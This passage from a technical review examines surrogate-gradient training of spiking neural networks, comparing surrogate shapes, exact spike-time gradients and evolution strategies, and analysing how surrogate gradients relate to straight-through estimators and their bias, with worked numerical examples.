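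They first compared three shapes: the fast sigmoid, the slope of the ordinary sigmoid, and the triangle. For each, they varied the steepness k and kept the peak at 1. The fast sigmoid worked over a wide range of steepness and learning rates. The other two worked over narrower ranges, probably because their gradients vanish faster away from the threshold, but their best accuracy was about the same as the fast sigmoid's. Setting k to 0, which makes the derivative 1 everywhere, cut accuracy to roughly the level of a network with no hidden layer. The surrogate apparently has to depend on the membrane potential, though its exact form matters much less.

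The next experiment used a taller surrogate, which seems closer to the true derivative of a step because that derivative is infinite at the threshold. In networks without recurrent connections, the taller surrogate did as well as the normal one when gradients were blocked from flowing through the reset. When they were allowed through the reset, it did worse, especially in deeper networks. When gradients also flowed through recurrent connections, accuracy fell to chance even with one hidden layer.

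Height matters in these cases because each step multiplies the backward signal by β − h. If h peaks at 10 and β is 0.8, this factor is −9.2 for a neuron at its threshold, and three such steps in a row multiply the signal by about −779. Without the reset path or recurrent connections, no such repeated product arises within a layer.

Zenke and Vogels also trained networks on more realistic data with the fast sigmoid at k = 10 and the reset path cut. The networks reached 97.4% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when each pixel's brightness determined the time of a spike. On the Spiking Heidelberg Digits, recordings of spoken digits converted to spikes, their best recurrent networks reached about 82%. On a set of spoken commands with 35 classes, recurrent networks reached 85.3% and feedforward ones 70%. Penalizing activity could usually reduce the number of spikes about a hundredfold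 before accuracy dropped noticeably, and 10 to 20 hidden-layer spikes were enough to classify an MNIST digit well. These were all fairly small classification networks, so the study gives limited evidence about deep networks or language models.

### Comparisons of surrogates from 2026

In *Surrogates, Spikes, and Sparsity*, Aliyev, Lopez and Adegbija (2026) varied the slope parameter of four surrogates from 1 to 48 on three datasets from event cameras, which record changes in brightness as spikes. They ran 40 trials of up to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) for each candidate. The fast sigmoid kept its accuracy over the widest range of slopes. With an exponential surrogate, k·exp(−b|x|), accuracy fell from above 90% to below 20% on two datasets after small increases in slope.

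Aliyev and colleagues attribute the collapse to vanishing gradients. The surrogate's scale is another possible cause, because k sets the height of the exponential surrogate, while the fast sigmoid peaks at 1 for every k. Their results also show that networks trained with different surrogates can reach similar accuracy but spike different amounts. On a gesture dataset, the exponential surrogate at a low slope gave 12.2% lower latency on their hardware than the fast sigmoid, but accuracy was 3.4% lower.

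Kang, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *A2SG*, tested a lopsided surrogate that rises in a straight line across a window around the threshold:

h(x) = x/(2b) + c, for −b ≤ x ≤ b

The offset c strongly affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 20.3% at c = 0.1, 49.4% at 0.3, 95.2% at 0.5 and 88.0% at 3. It varied by less than one percentage point between 0.5 and 1. Because h equals c − ½ at the lower edge of the window, any offset below 0.5 gives part of the window a negative slope, which makes some updates point the wrong way.

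Adapting the surrogate during training brings modest gains. Kang and colleagues combined the lopsided shape with a search for the best window width, which raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.84% to 95.29% but made training take about 15% longer. Nair, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *SAGE*, adjusted the slope in each block of Spikformer, a spiking version of the transformer, according to how much the block's attention heads differed. Accuracy rose from 95.51% to 96.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.21% to 78.69% on CIFAR-100. Their formula limits the slope to between 3.5 and 4.5, so a large effect would have been surprising.

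The surrogate's shape matters much more for some other kinds of step. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) uses an attention step in which only the highest score produces a spike. On GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, the model averaged 65.7% with the derivative of softmax as the surrogate and 40.4% with that of the rectifier. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, so its derivative depends on all the scores, while the rectifier treats each score separately. The tolerance that Zenke and Vogels found applies to thresholds on a single potential and does not necessarily extend to choices among several.

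Library comparisons provide rougher evidence. Spyx's *Surrogate Gradient Function Comparison* trained networks with six surrogates on the Spiking Heidelberg Digits. Five reached between 26% and 32% accuracy, and the one labelled a straight-through estimator reached 4.7%, where chance is 5%. This agrees with Zenke and Vogels's result for a constant derivative, but it is only an illustration because each surrogate had a single run of 15 epochs, the five better ones were still improving, and the straight-through version had the lowest learning rate. In *mlx-snn*, the straight-through estimator reached 46.28% on MNIST, against 93.65% for the fast sigmoid and 92.44% for the arctangent. That paper attributes the low accuracy to a narrow gradient window, so its straight-through estimator cannot be a constant derivative, which has no window.

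### Exact gradients of spike times

A spike is a jump, but the time at which it occurs usually changes smoothly with the weights. In continuous time a neuron fires at the moment t when its potential U reaches the threshold. Differentiating this condition gives

dt/dw = −(∂U/∂w)/(∂U/∂t)

Suppose the potential is rising by 0.5 per millisecond when it reaches the threshold, and a small increase in w lifts it by 0.02. The spike then comes 0.04 milliseconds earlier, so the gradient of the spike time with respect to w can be computed without a surrogate.

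SpikeProp, an early method of this kind, used a linear approximation to the spike times. Neftci and colleagues explain that it needed every hidden neuron to fire exactly once per trial, because a silent neuron has no spike time to differentiate. EventProp, which Wunderlich and Pehle published in 2021, gives exact gradients for LIF networks in which neurons fire any number of times. It runs a second set of equations backward in time, with error signals that jump at the recorded spikes. Nowotny, Turner and Knight later applied it to spoken-word datasets and found that success depended strongly on the choice of loss.

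The main weakness of exact gradients is that they carry no information about spikes that do not yet exist. In the worked example, the neuron reached 0.924 at step 5 and stayed silent. If the loss depends only on output spikes, the exact derivative there is zero, while the surrogate derivative was −1.11 and led to the missing spike. The exact derivative also grows without limit when the potential barely touches the threshold, because ∂U/∂t is then close to zero. Exact gradients work well for adjusting the timing of existing spikes, but they need a suitable loss or an extra penalty to make silent neurons fire. Surrogate gradients can do both, but they are biased.

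On simple tasks, networks trained with surrogate gradients are about as accurate as networks that compute with spike times. Zenke and Vogels describe their 97.4% accuracy on MNIST as comparable to earlier spike-time results.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies need no derivative inside the network. They add random noise to the weights, run many altered copies of the network, and move the weights towards the copies that scored better. With P pairs of copies, noise size σ and score F, the estimate is

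g = (1/(2Pσ)) · Σ [F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε)] · ε

where θ is the list of weights and ε is a fresh random vector for each pair. The average of this estimate is the true gradient of the score after smoothing by the noise. The method works for any network that can produce a score, including one on a chip that cannot run backpropagation. Its drawback, as with REINFORCE, is high variance in large networks.

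*Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (Patankar and Gowda, 2026) compared surrogate gradients with evolution strategies on N-MNIST, a version of MNIST recorded with an event camera. The network had 64 hidden neurons and about 149,000 weights and biases. Surrogate gradients reached 94.03% accuracy. Ordinary evolution strategies reached 76.17%, and a version that builds its noise from much smaller matrices reached 79.21%.

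The gap of about 15 percentage points is probably not inherent to the method. Patankar and Gowda give the short run of the evolution strategies, only 100 rounds, as a main reason for the lower accuracy. They used three random seeds, and in a closely related setting one run fell to 58.42% while the other two stayed near 79%.

### What surrogate-trained networks achieve in 2026

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that QKFormer, a spiking network with 65 million parameters trained with surrogate gradients, reaches 85.65% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. The paper describes this as comparable to modest conventional transformers of similar size. It adds that learning rules based only on local activity, as in biological synapses, have not scaled in the same way.

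| Network | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spikformer | 66 million | 74.8% |
| E-SpikeFormer | 173 million | 84.7% |
| E-SpikeFormer with the adaptive surrogate of Kang and colleagues | 173 million | 85.43% |
| QKFormer | 65 million | 85.65% |

E-SpikeFormer replaces trains of spikes with whole numbers from 0 to 4 during training, so it is not a plain LIF network. The better surrogate added 0.7 percentage points to the large version and 0.1 to a version with 10 million parameters. Network design has made a much larger difference, with a gap of almost 11 points between Spikformer and QKFormer.

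Spiking networks are further behind in language modelling. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, trained spiking models with the arctangent surrogate and compared them with transformers and with non-spiking models of the same basic design (RWKV). They measured the loss in nats per token (lower is better) at the best model size for each amount of computation.

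| Computation (operations) | Transformer | Non-spiking RWKV | Spiking RWKV | Reported cost of spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.338 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 | 0.305 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 | 0.266 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 0.225 |

A loss gap of 0.225 nats means that the spiking model gives the correct next token a probability about 20% lower on average. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the gap shrinks steadily with computation, but elsewhere in the paper they list lower spiking losses for the two middle budgets, 3.441 and 3.256. With those values, the gap falls from 0.338 to 0.264 and 0.226, then stays at about 0.227. The gap still shrinks overall, but the evidence that it keeps shrinking at larger budgets is weak.

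The comparison also can't show how much of the performance gap comes from gradient bias. A spiking model sends only zeros and ones between its units, so it might do worse than a non-spiking model even with a perfect training method.

Larger spiking language models exist, but they were trained differently. In *BiSpikCLM*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to imitate the outputs and internal signals of a conventional model. It averaged 42.19% on eight question-answering and reasoning tests, against 49.73% for OPT-1.3B, a conventional model of the same size, and used an estimated 10.6% of OPT-1.3B's energy per inference. It was trained on 10 billion tokens, compared with 180 billion for OPT, so the accuracy gap again has several possible causes. *NeuronSpark* (2026) used a sigmoid surrogate to pretrain a spiking language model, with a 1.26-billion-parameter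 version for hardware tests. The run ended at a training loss of about 3.5, when the rental of its eight processors expired. According to Guo and colleagues, existing spiking models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were made by quantising conventional models after training, so they are not evidence that surrogate gradients work at that size.

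## Whether surrogate gradients are a special case of the STE

The answer depends on what "STE" means, and three meanings are in use.

| Meaning of "STE" | Substitute derivative | How surrogate gradients relate to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity STE | The constant 1 | The STE is one surrogate gradient among many |
| Broad sense | Any nonzero function | Every surrogate gradient is an STE, applied at every time step |
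| Noise-matched STE | The slope of the firing probability | The two agree if the surrogate equals that slope |

For example, the LIF neuron in the previous section had a potential of 0.924 at step 5, just below its threshold of 1. At that potential, the identity STE gives a slope of 1, and the fast sigmoid from that section gives 0.321. If the neuron instead fired at random, with a sigmoid firing probability of steepness 10, the noise-matched slope would be 2.17. All three rules are STEs in the broad sense.

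Authors switch between these meanings, sometimes within one paper. Gygax and Zenke first write that surrogate gradients in stochastic binary networks are known as the STE. Later they describe the STE as the rule that sets the slope to 1. They contrast it with surrogate gradients, which have a curved slope and are usually used to train deterministic networks. *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* also uses the name only for a slope of 1.

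Under the broad meaning, surrogate gradients are a special case of the STE by definition, so we can infer little from this about how well either method works. Applying a substitute derivative at every time step doesn't distinguish the two methods either, because a recurrent network with quantised activations also does this. The noise-matched meaning is more informative because it relates the surrogate to a random network whose expected loss has a true gradient.

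### The equality for a single unit

Gygax and Zenke start with a unit with no memory. It has potential u and threshold θ, and it fires with probability F = σ(β(u − θ)), where σ is the logistic sigmoid and β sets the steepness. They compare three ways of computing how the output y changes with a weight w.

With β = 10, a potential 0.1 above the threshold, and an input of 1, the firing probability is σ(1) = 0.731. The surrogate gradient replaces the slope of the step with the slope of a sigmoid of the same steepness, which is 10 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 1.966. Differentiating the expected output, which equals the firing probability, also gives 1.966. As a check, raising w by 0.01 raises the probability from 0.7311 to 0.7503, or 1.92 per unit of w, and this ratio approaches 1.966 as the change in w shrinks. The smoothed stochastic derivative also gives 1.966.

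The steepness has to match. A surrogate with β = 5 would give 1.175 for the same unit.

The equality between the three methods also holds only for the slope of the unit's output. Suppose the unit should stay silent and the loss is ½y². A deterministic unit with this potential always fires, so its surrogate gradient is 1 × 1.966 = 1.966. The random unit's surrogate gradient is 1.966 when it fires and 0 when it does not, which averages 1.437. The true gradient of the expected loss is 1.966 × (½ − 0) = 0.983. The curved loss therefore biases the surrogate gradient for both units, and more so for the deterministic unit in this case.

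### Smoothed stochastic derivatives

*Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to differentiate programs that contain random choices, such as coin flips. The stochastic derivative it defines has three parts: δ, the ordinary derivative of whatever changes smoothly; w, the rate at which a jump becomes more likely as the parameter changes; and Y, the value after the jump.

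A program can simulate a coin X that shows 1 with probability p = 0.6 by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and returning 1 if the number is at least 0.4. Raising p by a small amount d lowers the cutoff to 0.4 − d. A result of 1 stays 1, but a result of 0 becomes 1 with probability d/0.4 = 2.5d. So after a 0, the weight w is 2.5 and the new value Y is 1, and after a 1 nothing changes. The average of w(Y − X) is 0.4 × 2.5 × 1 = 1, which is the correct derivative of the expected value p.

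Lowering p gives another version, in which only a coin that showed 1 can flip. Here w(Y − X) is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.667 after a 1 and 0 after a 0. Its average is also 1.

Backpropagation needs a single number at each step, so it can't use the three parts directly. Smoothing replaces them with the average of δ + w(Y − X) given the outcome that occurred. The upward version becomes 2.5 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, and the downward version becomes 0 after a 0 and 1.667 after a 1. Weighting the upward version by 0.4 and the downward one by 0.6 gives exactly 1 after either outcome. The coin flip therefore has slope 1 with respect to its own probability, and the chain rule multiplies this by the slope of the firing probability. The result is the noise-matched STE, which Arya and colleagues recover as a special case.

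Smoothing introduces bias. If the next operation squares the coin's value, the expected result is still p, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so the correct derivative is still 1. The unsmoothed version compares the squares of the old and new values, which gives the correct derivative. The smoothed version uses the slope of the square, 2X, which averages 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

The 0.4 and 0.6 weights are also a choice, since any weights that add up to 1 are valid. Equal weights would give the correct answer of 1 for the square. Walker and colleagues define essentially the same family in a different way, as "importance-weighted" straight-through estimators. Their mixing parameter sets how much the estimate relies on the loss's slope at 1 rather than at 0, and setting it to the firing probability gives the ordinary STE. The theory of stochastic derivatives therefore justifies the STE as a reasonable choice,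 but not the only one.

To extend the argument to several layers, Gygax and Zenke fix the spikes from one forward pass and take each layer's expected output given the spikes from the layer below. They can then treat each neuron as a single unit, so the surrogate gradient of the whole random network equals the smoothed stochastic derivative if each surrogate matches its neuron's noise. The argument also applies to LIF neurons, because their current and potential only filter the input before the threshold.

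### Which surrogates match a firing probability

A firing probability rises from 0 to 1, so the area under its slope must be 1. Of the three surrogates in the previous section, the arctangent and triangular ones have area 1 at the settings given there and match Cauchy and triangular noise, respectively. The fast sigmoid 1/(1 + k|x|)² has area 2/k, which is 0.08 for k = 25, so it has the shape of a noise density but is 12.5 times too small. The constant 1 has infinite area, so it can't match any noise distribution.

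An error in scale compounds across layers. In a plain feedforward network without the reset path, the error only rescales each layer's gradient, and an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, largely corrects for it. With the reset path or recurrent connections, the backward pass sums paths with different numbers of surrogate factors, so the error also changes the gradient's direction.

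Strict matching requires both the full height of the slope and the path through the reset. This combination trained worse in Zenke and Vogels's experiments. When Gygax and Zenke scaled the surrogate down, performance was the same with or without the reset path.

### The same recursion in both methods

Walker and colleagues reach a similar result by comparing backward passes. In a random binary network, the exact gradient again depends on L₁ − L₀, the difference in expected loss between a neuron firing and staying silent. Writing Dᵢ for this difference at neuron i, the STE approximates it from the neurons k that receive i's output through weights wₖᵢ and have total inputs aₖ:

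Dᵢ ≈ Σₖ wₖᵢ · F′(aₖ) · Dₖ

The surrogate gradient uses

∂L/∂oᵢ = Σₖ wₖᵢ · S′(aₖ) · ∂L/∂oₖ

where S′ is the surrogate derivative. Their Proposition 1 states that the two recursions are the same if S′ equals F′ and the derivative ∂L/∂o stands in for the difference D.

This makes the two methods equal, but both still approximate the exact gradient. Suppose neuron i feeds neuron k with a weight of 2, and k's input is −1 when i is silent and 1 when it fires. With a sigmoid F, k's firing probability rises from 0.269 to 0.731, a change of 0.462. The recursion estimates this change as 2 × 0.197 = 0.393, which is 15% too low. If the weight is 0.2 and the input moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the error is below 0.2%. Walker and colleagues also derive conditions under which the error disappears.

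They conclude that surrogate gradients in a deterministic network estimate the gradient of a corresponding noisy network. That is true of the backward formula, but the deterministic network's forward pass produces different spikes from the noisy network's.

### What a deterministic network loses

Most spiking networks are deterministic, so the equalities above do not apply to them directly. A stochastic network produces a different spike pattern on each run, and its updates average over these patterns, whereas a deterministic network produces only one pattern for each input. Gygax and Zenke call the resulting error a selection bias and report that it is often small in practice.

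Shekhovtsov and Yanush bound this error for a single layer with ±1 outputs. Their bound shrinks as the noisy layer becomes more likely to produce exactly the same pattern as the deterministic layer. In wide layers this probability can be low even when every unit is nearly certain to agree. For 100 units that each agree with probability 0.99, it is 0.37. They also show that in some networks widening the layer reduces the error for a different reason, by making the loss closer to linear in each unit.

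The surrogate's slope also loses its justification when the unit is deterministic. A deterministic unit is the limit of a random one as β goes to infinity, so the matching slope becomes infinitely tall and narrow. At β = 100, the slope is 25 at the threshold and 0.0045 at a distance of 0.1. Practical surrogates are much flatter because training becomes unstable near the limit.

Finally, surrogate gradients in a deterministic network are generally not the gradient of any function. If they were, the changes computed from them would sum to zero around any closed loop of weight settings. The table follows a loop that starts and ends at w = 0.1 and v = 1, for a network with output y = v·S, where S is 1 if w is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the triangular surrogate 1 − |w|. The last column shows the average for a random unit with matching noise, which fires with probability 0.595 at w = 0.1 and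 0.755 at w = 0.3.

| Move | Predicted change in y, deterministic | Predicted change in y, random |
|---|---|---|
| w from 0.1 to 0.3, with v = 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| v from 1 to 2, with w = 0.3 | 1 | 0.755 |
| w from 0.3 to 0.1, with v = 2 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| v from 2 to 1, with w = 0.1 | −1 | −0.595 |
| Total | −0.16 | 0 |

The network is back where it started, but the deterministic surrogate predicts that its output has fallen by 0.16. The surrogate derivative for w treats S as rising gradually with w, while the derivative for v uses the actual value of S, which stays at 1. In the random network, the average of S does rise gradually with w, so the two derivatives are consistent.

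Gygax and Zenke ran this test on a five-weight network and a circular loop. The surrogate total was nonzero and stayed nonzero with smaller integration steps. The total for the true derivative of a smooth version of the network was zero.

These losses don't stop deterministic networks from learning. On the Spiking Heidelberg Digits, Gygax and Zenke trained the same convolutional network with and without escape noise. Test accuracy was 85.1% with noise and 84.3% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The network trained with noise worked equally well with the noise off, but the one trained without noise did poorly with it on. This experiment doesn't test whether matching helps, because even the noisy network combined sigmoid noise with a fast-sigmoid surrogate.

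### Two axioms for straight-through estimators

In *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, Hooper and Shekhovtsov (2026) give a more formal criterion for what counts as an STE. They consider estimators that use a substitute derivative to pass a gradient back through a random discrete choice, and require them to have two properties.

The first is linearity. If Ĵ[L] is the estimated gradient for the loss L, then

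Ĵ[L₁ + L₂] = Ĵ[L₁] + Ĵ[L₂]

The second is that the estimator Ĵ is unbiased for any linear loss. If φ is the numerical code of the discrete value and L(φ) = aᵀφ for some constant vector a, then E[Ĵ] = J, where J is the true gradient of the expected loss.

*Bias-Variance Tradeoffs in Single-Sample Binary Gradient Estimators* (Shekhovtsov, 2021) shows, for one binary unit, that the noise-matched STE satisfies the second axiom. The true gradient with respect to the firing probability p is L(1) − L(0), and the STE returns the slope of L at the value the unit took. For a linear loss, both equal the same constant, so the STE has zero bias and zero variance.

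According to Hooper and Shekhovtsov, the family includes these existing estimators:

- ST, the noise-matched STE
- FouST, a set of modifications meant to reduce the bias and variance of ST
- DARN, which comes from work on deep autoregressive networks
- ZGR, a limiting case of a smoothed estimator with reduced variance
- ReinMax, which they prove is identical to ZGR

They also derive ST and ZGR as optimal members of the family, and find new members that minimise an approximate measure of variance under limits on the bias. Their new estimator did better than existing ones at training variational autoencoders with discrete codes.

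The second axiom excludes some rules with "straight-through" in their name, such as straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. This estimator makes a discrete choice on the forward pass and differentiates a smoothed version of it on the backward pass, with a temperature that controls the smoothing. For a binary unit with firing probability ½, the correct slope with respect to the unit's input is 0.25. At temperature 1, the estimator averages only 1/6, even for a linear loss. Shekhovtsov proves that the bias disappears as the temperature approaches zero, but the variance then grows without limit.

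A deterministic spiking surrogate satisfies the first axiom. With the spikes fixed, the backward pass multiplies the incoming gradients by fixed factors and adds the results, so the gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients.

The surrogate gradient fails the second axiom if the reference is the deterministic network. For a linear loss a·S, the true gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, while the surrogate gradient is a·h(u), where h is the surrogate derivative. It would satisfy the axiom only if h were zero, but then it couldn't train anything.

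If the reference is a noisy version of the unit, the correct gradient is a·F′(u), and the surrogate passes exactly when h = F′. The forward pass can stay deterministic, because a linear loss has the same slope whether or not the unit fires. The arctangent surrogate at its default setting passes with Cauchy noise, while the fast sigmoid at k = 25 fails because of its scale. The missing noise in the forward pass affects the gradient only when the loss is curved, as in the ½y² example, so the axiom does not test for it.

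### When different estimators give the same training run

Two estimators can return different gradients and still produce nearly the same trained network. *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* proves this for weight quantisers under certain conditions. It compares a network that uses a custom surrogate derivative q for its weights with one that uses the identity STE.

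The idea is to measure how long a latent weight takes to cross a quantisation bin, which is the range of latent values that round to the same level. Where q is small the weight moves slowly, so the time to cross a short stretch is proportional to 1/q. For a bin of width Δ with boundaries w₋ and w₊, the paper defines a learning-rate factor

α = Δ / ∫ ds/q(s), integrated from w₋ to w₊

and a map that gives the STE network its starting weights

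M(w) = b + α · ∫ ds/q(s), integrated from b to w

where b is any bin boundary. The STE network uses α times the original learning rate. The map leaves the boundaries in place and moves the points between them, so that both weights should reach a boundary at about the same time. The paper assumes that q repeats from bin to bin.

As an example, take the bin from 0 to 0.5 in the 2-bit quantiser described earlier, and let

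q(s) = 1/(2 − 4·|s − 0.25|)

This surrogate is 0.5 in the middle of the bin and 1 at the boundaries. The integral of 1/q over the bin is 0.75, so α = 0.5/0.75 = 0.667. The map moves a weight at 0.1 to 0.08 and a weight at 0.4 to 0.42, and leaves a weight at 0.25 unchanged.

Suppose the weight starts at 0.4, the learning rate is 0.01 and the gradient with respect to the rounded weight is −1. The custom surrogate is 0.714 at 0.4, so the weight moves to 0.40714, which M maps to 0.42660. The STE weight starts at 0.42 and moves by 0.667 × 0.01 to 0.42667. After one update, the two differ by 0.00007. If the gradient stays the same, both need about 12 updates to reach the boundary at 0.5. An STE weight that started at 0.4 with the original learning rate would need 10.

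Theorem 5.1 of the paper covers plain gradient descent. Let Eₜ be the distance between the mapped custom weight and the STE weight after t updates. Then

Eₜ₊₁ ≤ Eₜ + εα·|gₜ − g′ₜ| + (L′/2)·(εL₊gₜ/L₋)²

Here ε is the learning rate, and gₜ and g′ₜ are the gradients with respect to the rounded weight in the custom and STE networks. The surrogate must stay between two positive bounds, L₋ and L₊, and L′ limits how quickly it can change. In the example the last term is 0.0008, well above the actual gap. The proof drops a factor of α from this term, but the bound still holds here because α is below 1.

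Theorem 5.2 covers Adam and requires no change to the learning rate or the starting weights. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of its size, so if the surrogate multiplies recent gradients by roughly the same number, that number cancels. The theorem bounds the growth of the gap in the same way, with one term for the difference between the two runs' updates and another proportional to ε². The proof ignores the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator, so the cancellation is less exact for very small gradients.

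Both theorems require a surrogate that never reaches zero, which excludes the clipped identity. For that case, the paper compares the custom surrogate with a clipped identity instead of the plain identity.

Neither theorem limits the gap at the end of training. While the two networks have the same rounded weights, their gradients on the same data are identical and the gap grows very slowly. Once some rounded weights differ, the gradients differ too, and the runs can drift apart.

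### The MNIST and ResNet50 tests

The paper tested the theorems on a small convolutional network for MNIST and on ResNet50, a much larger image classifier, for ImageNet. Both had 2-bit weights and unquantised activations, and the custom surrogate consisted of pieces of the tanh curve. The table gives the share of rounded weights that were the same in two networks after training.

| Comparison | MNIST | ResNet50 |
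|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent: custom and adjusted STE | 98.31% | 68.94% |
| Gradient descent: custom and STE without remapped weights | 96.53% | 67.53% |
| Gradient descent: custom and custom with 1% higher learning rate | 98.66% | 75.64% |
| Adam: custom and STE | 94.42% | 72.22% |
| Adam: custom and custom with 1% higher learning rate | 95.4% | 76.32% |

The gradient descent runs used momentum, and the paper proves a similar theorem for that case. The prediction holds well on MNIST, but on ResNet50 almost a third of the rounded weights differ, and remapping the starting weights raises agreement by only 1.4 percentage points. The two ResNet50 networks also shared the first 10% of training, which should make them more alike. Replacing the estimator changed noticeably more rounded weights than changing the learning rate by 1% did, although the paper describes the two effects as similar.

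The accuracy results are stronger evidence that the choice of estimator matters little for weights. On MNIST, the two estimators' validation accuracies differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. On ResNet50, the STE scored 69.83% against 68.77% for the custom surrogate with gradient descent, and 70.01% against 69.37% with Adam. The STE is the simpler rule, and it did at least as well even though many weights differed between the two networks.

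### Why the result does not extend to spikes

The proofs cover only weight quantisers, but a spike is a quantised activation. The paper states this limit and suggests that some published gains from custom surrogates may come from using them on activations, where the equivalence doesn't hold.

A weight's surrogate is the same for every training example, so it acts like a learning rate for that weight and can't change which way the weight moves. A spiking neuron's surrogate, however, depends on the neuron's membrane potential, which differs between examples and time steps.

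Suppose a weight feeds a spiking neuron, the input is 1 in two training examples, and the gradients arriving at the neuron's output are 1 and −2. If the neuron is near its threshold in the first example and far from it in the second, the surrogate slopes might be 0.9 and 0.1. The surrogate gradient for the weight is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, while the identity STE gives 1 − 2 = −1. Gradient descent therefore lowers the weight with the surrogate gradient and raises it with the identity STE, so multiplying the learning rate by a positive factor cannot make the two updates equal. Zenke and Vogels's poor results with a constant surrogate are consistent with this.

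If a spiking network also has quantised weights, the theorems still apply to those weights when both training runs use the same surrogate for the spikes. This is because the proofs rely only on the signal that reaches each rounded weight, which doesn't have to be a true gradient.

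## What the bias is measured against, and how large it is in one layer

Bias is an estimator's average minus the true gradient, but in a network with step activations, the "true gradient" can mean three things. It can be the derivative of the deterministic network's loss on a given example, of the expected loss when the units fire at random, or of the population loss, which averages over the whole data distribution. An estimator can be unbiased relative to one of these gradients and heavily biased relative to another.

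### Three reference gradients

The table is for a unit that outputs 1 when x + v is above zero and 0 otherwise, where x is the input and v is a trainable number. The target output is 0, so the loss is the unit's output. The input x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 across the data. The current value of v is 0.4, and the current example has x = 0.2. The table gives the true gradient for v under each reference, and the bias of two surrogate derivatives, the constant 1 and the slope of the logistic sigmoid.

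| Reference | True gradient | Bias of the constant 1 | Bias of the sigmoid slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic loss on this example | 0 | 1 | 0.229 |
| Expected loss on this example, with logistic noise | 0.229 | 0.771 | 0 |
| Population loss of the deterministic unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.276 |

The deterministic loss has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so measuring bias against it counts every useful update entirely as error. Dividing a surrogate by ten would cut this bias to a tenth without improving the update's direction. The direction can't be checked either, because a zero gradient has none. Gygax and Zenke therefore compare surrogate gradients with those of networks of steep sigmoids, which have a nonzero gradient.

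Adding noise helps only if averaging comes before differentiation. Each draw still has a derivative of zero, as *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) notes for thresholded uniform noise, so averaging the derivatives gives zero instead of 0.229. The reference gradient also depends on the noise. With uniform noise between −1 and 1, the true gradient in the second row would be 0.5, so a claim that an estimator is biased is hard to interpret without knowing which noise the reference uses.

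The expected loss can be a reasonable target even for a network that will run without noise. Shekhovtsov and colleagues prove that if each unit's threshold and input scale are freely adjustable, some noise-free network does at least as well on the expected loss as the best noisy one. The expected loss is an average over noise draws, so at least one draw gives a loss no higher than the average. Shifting the thresholds by that draw, and then scaling up the weights until the noise no longer matters, gives the noise-free network. The argument fails for convolutional layers, where many image positions share one threshold but the noise differs at each.

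Variation in the data smooths the population loss, much as noise does. Each example makes the unit switch at a different value of v, so the average loss over ten examples is a staircase of ten small steps, and over a continuous distribution it is a smooth slope. *Beyond Discreteness* (2025) explains that STEs are hard to analyze because the loss on a single sample has no valid gradient. Theorists have often studied the population loss instead, as Yin and colleagues did for Gaussian inputs.

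Nobody can compute this reference exactly for real data, and *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) points out that convergence on the population loss does not by itself explain how well a network trained on finite data handles new data. Averaging over inputs also smooths only the first layer of steps, according to Shekhovtsov and Yanush. Suppose a second-layer unit receives a single 0-or-1 signal through a weight w and fires when the weighted signal exceeds 0.5. It switches at w = 0.5 for every example whose signal is 1, so the population loss jumps there.

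The expected loss of a noisy network has neither problem, and for one layer the STE follows directly from its gradient. The rest of this analysis uses this expected loss as the reference.

### From a flipped unit to a slope

Consider a layer of n units that each output +1 or −1. Unit i outputs +1 with probability F(aᵢ), where aᵢ is its input, and the units fire independently. The loss L(x) depends on the whole pattern x. Changing aᵢ alters only how often unit i outputs +1, so the exact gradient is

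∂E[L]/∂aᵢ = F′(aᵢ) · E[L(xᵢ = +1) − L(xᵢ = −1)]

where the average is over the other units. This is the difference L₁ − L₀ from the start of the report, now for a unit with neighbours.

One can estimate it by drawing a pattern x, flipping unit i and evaluating the loss again. Writing x↓ᵢ for the flipped pattern, the estimate is

ĝᵢ = F′(aᵢ) · xᵢ · (L(x) − L(x↓ᵢ))

The factor xᵢ ensures that the two losses are subtracted in the right order, whichever value the unit took. This estimator is unbiased, and its variance comes only from the other units. It has several names, including local expectation gradient and RAM. According to *Reparameterization trick for discrete variables* (2016), which introduced a version of it, the variance never exceeds that of REINFORCE with the best baseline that depends on the input.

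The drawback is again the number of loss evaluations, 201 for a layer of 200 units. *Improved Gradient-Based Optimization Over Discrete Distributions* (2018) uses RAM as the benchmark for other estimators but describes it as practical only for models of moderate size.

The STE avoids the flips by assuming that the loss is a straight line between the two values. A flip moves xᵢ by 2, so

L(x) − L(x↓ᵢ) ≈ 2xᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ

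Substituting this into ĝᵢ, and using xᵢ² = 1, gives

ĝᵢ = 2F′(aᵢ) · ∂L/∂xᵢ

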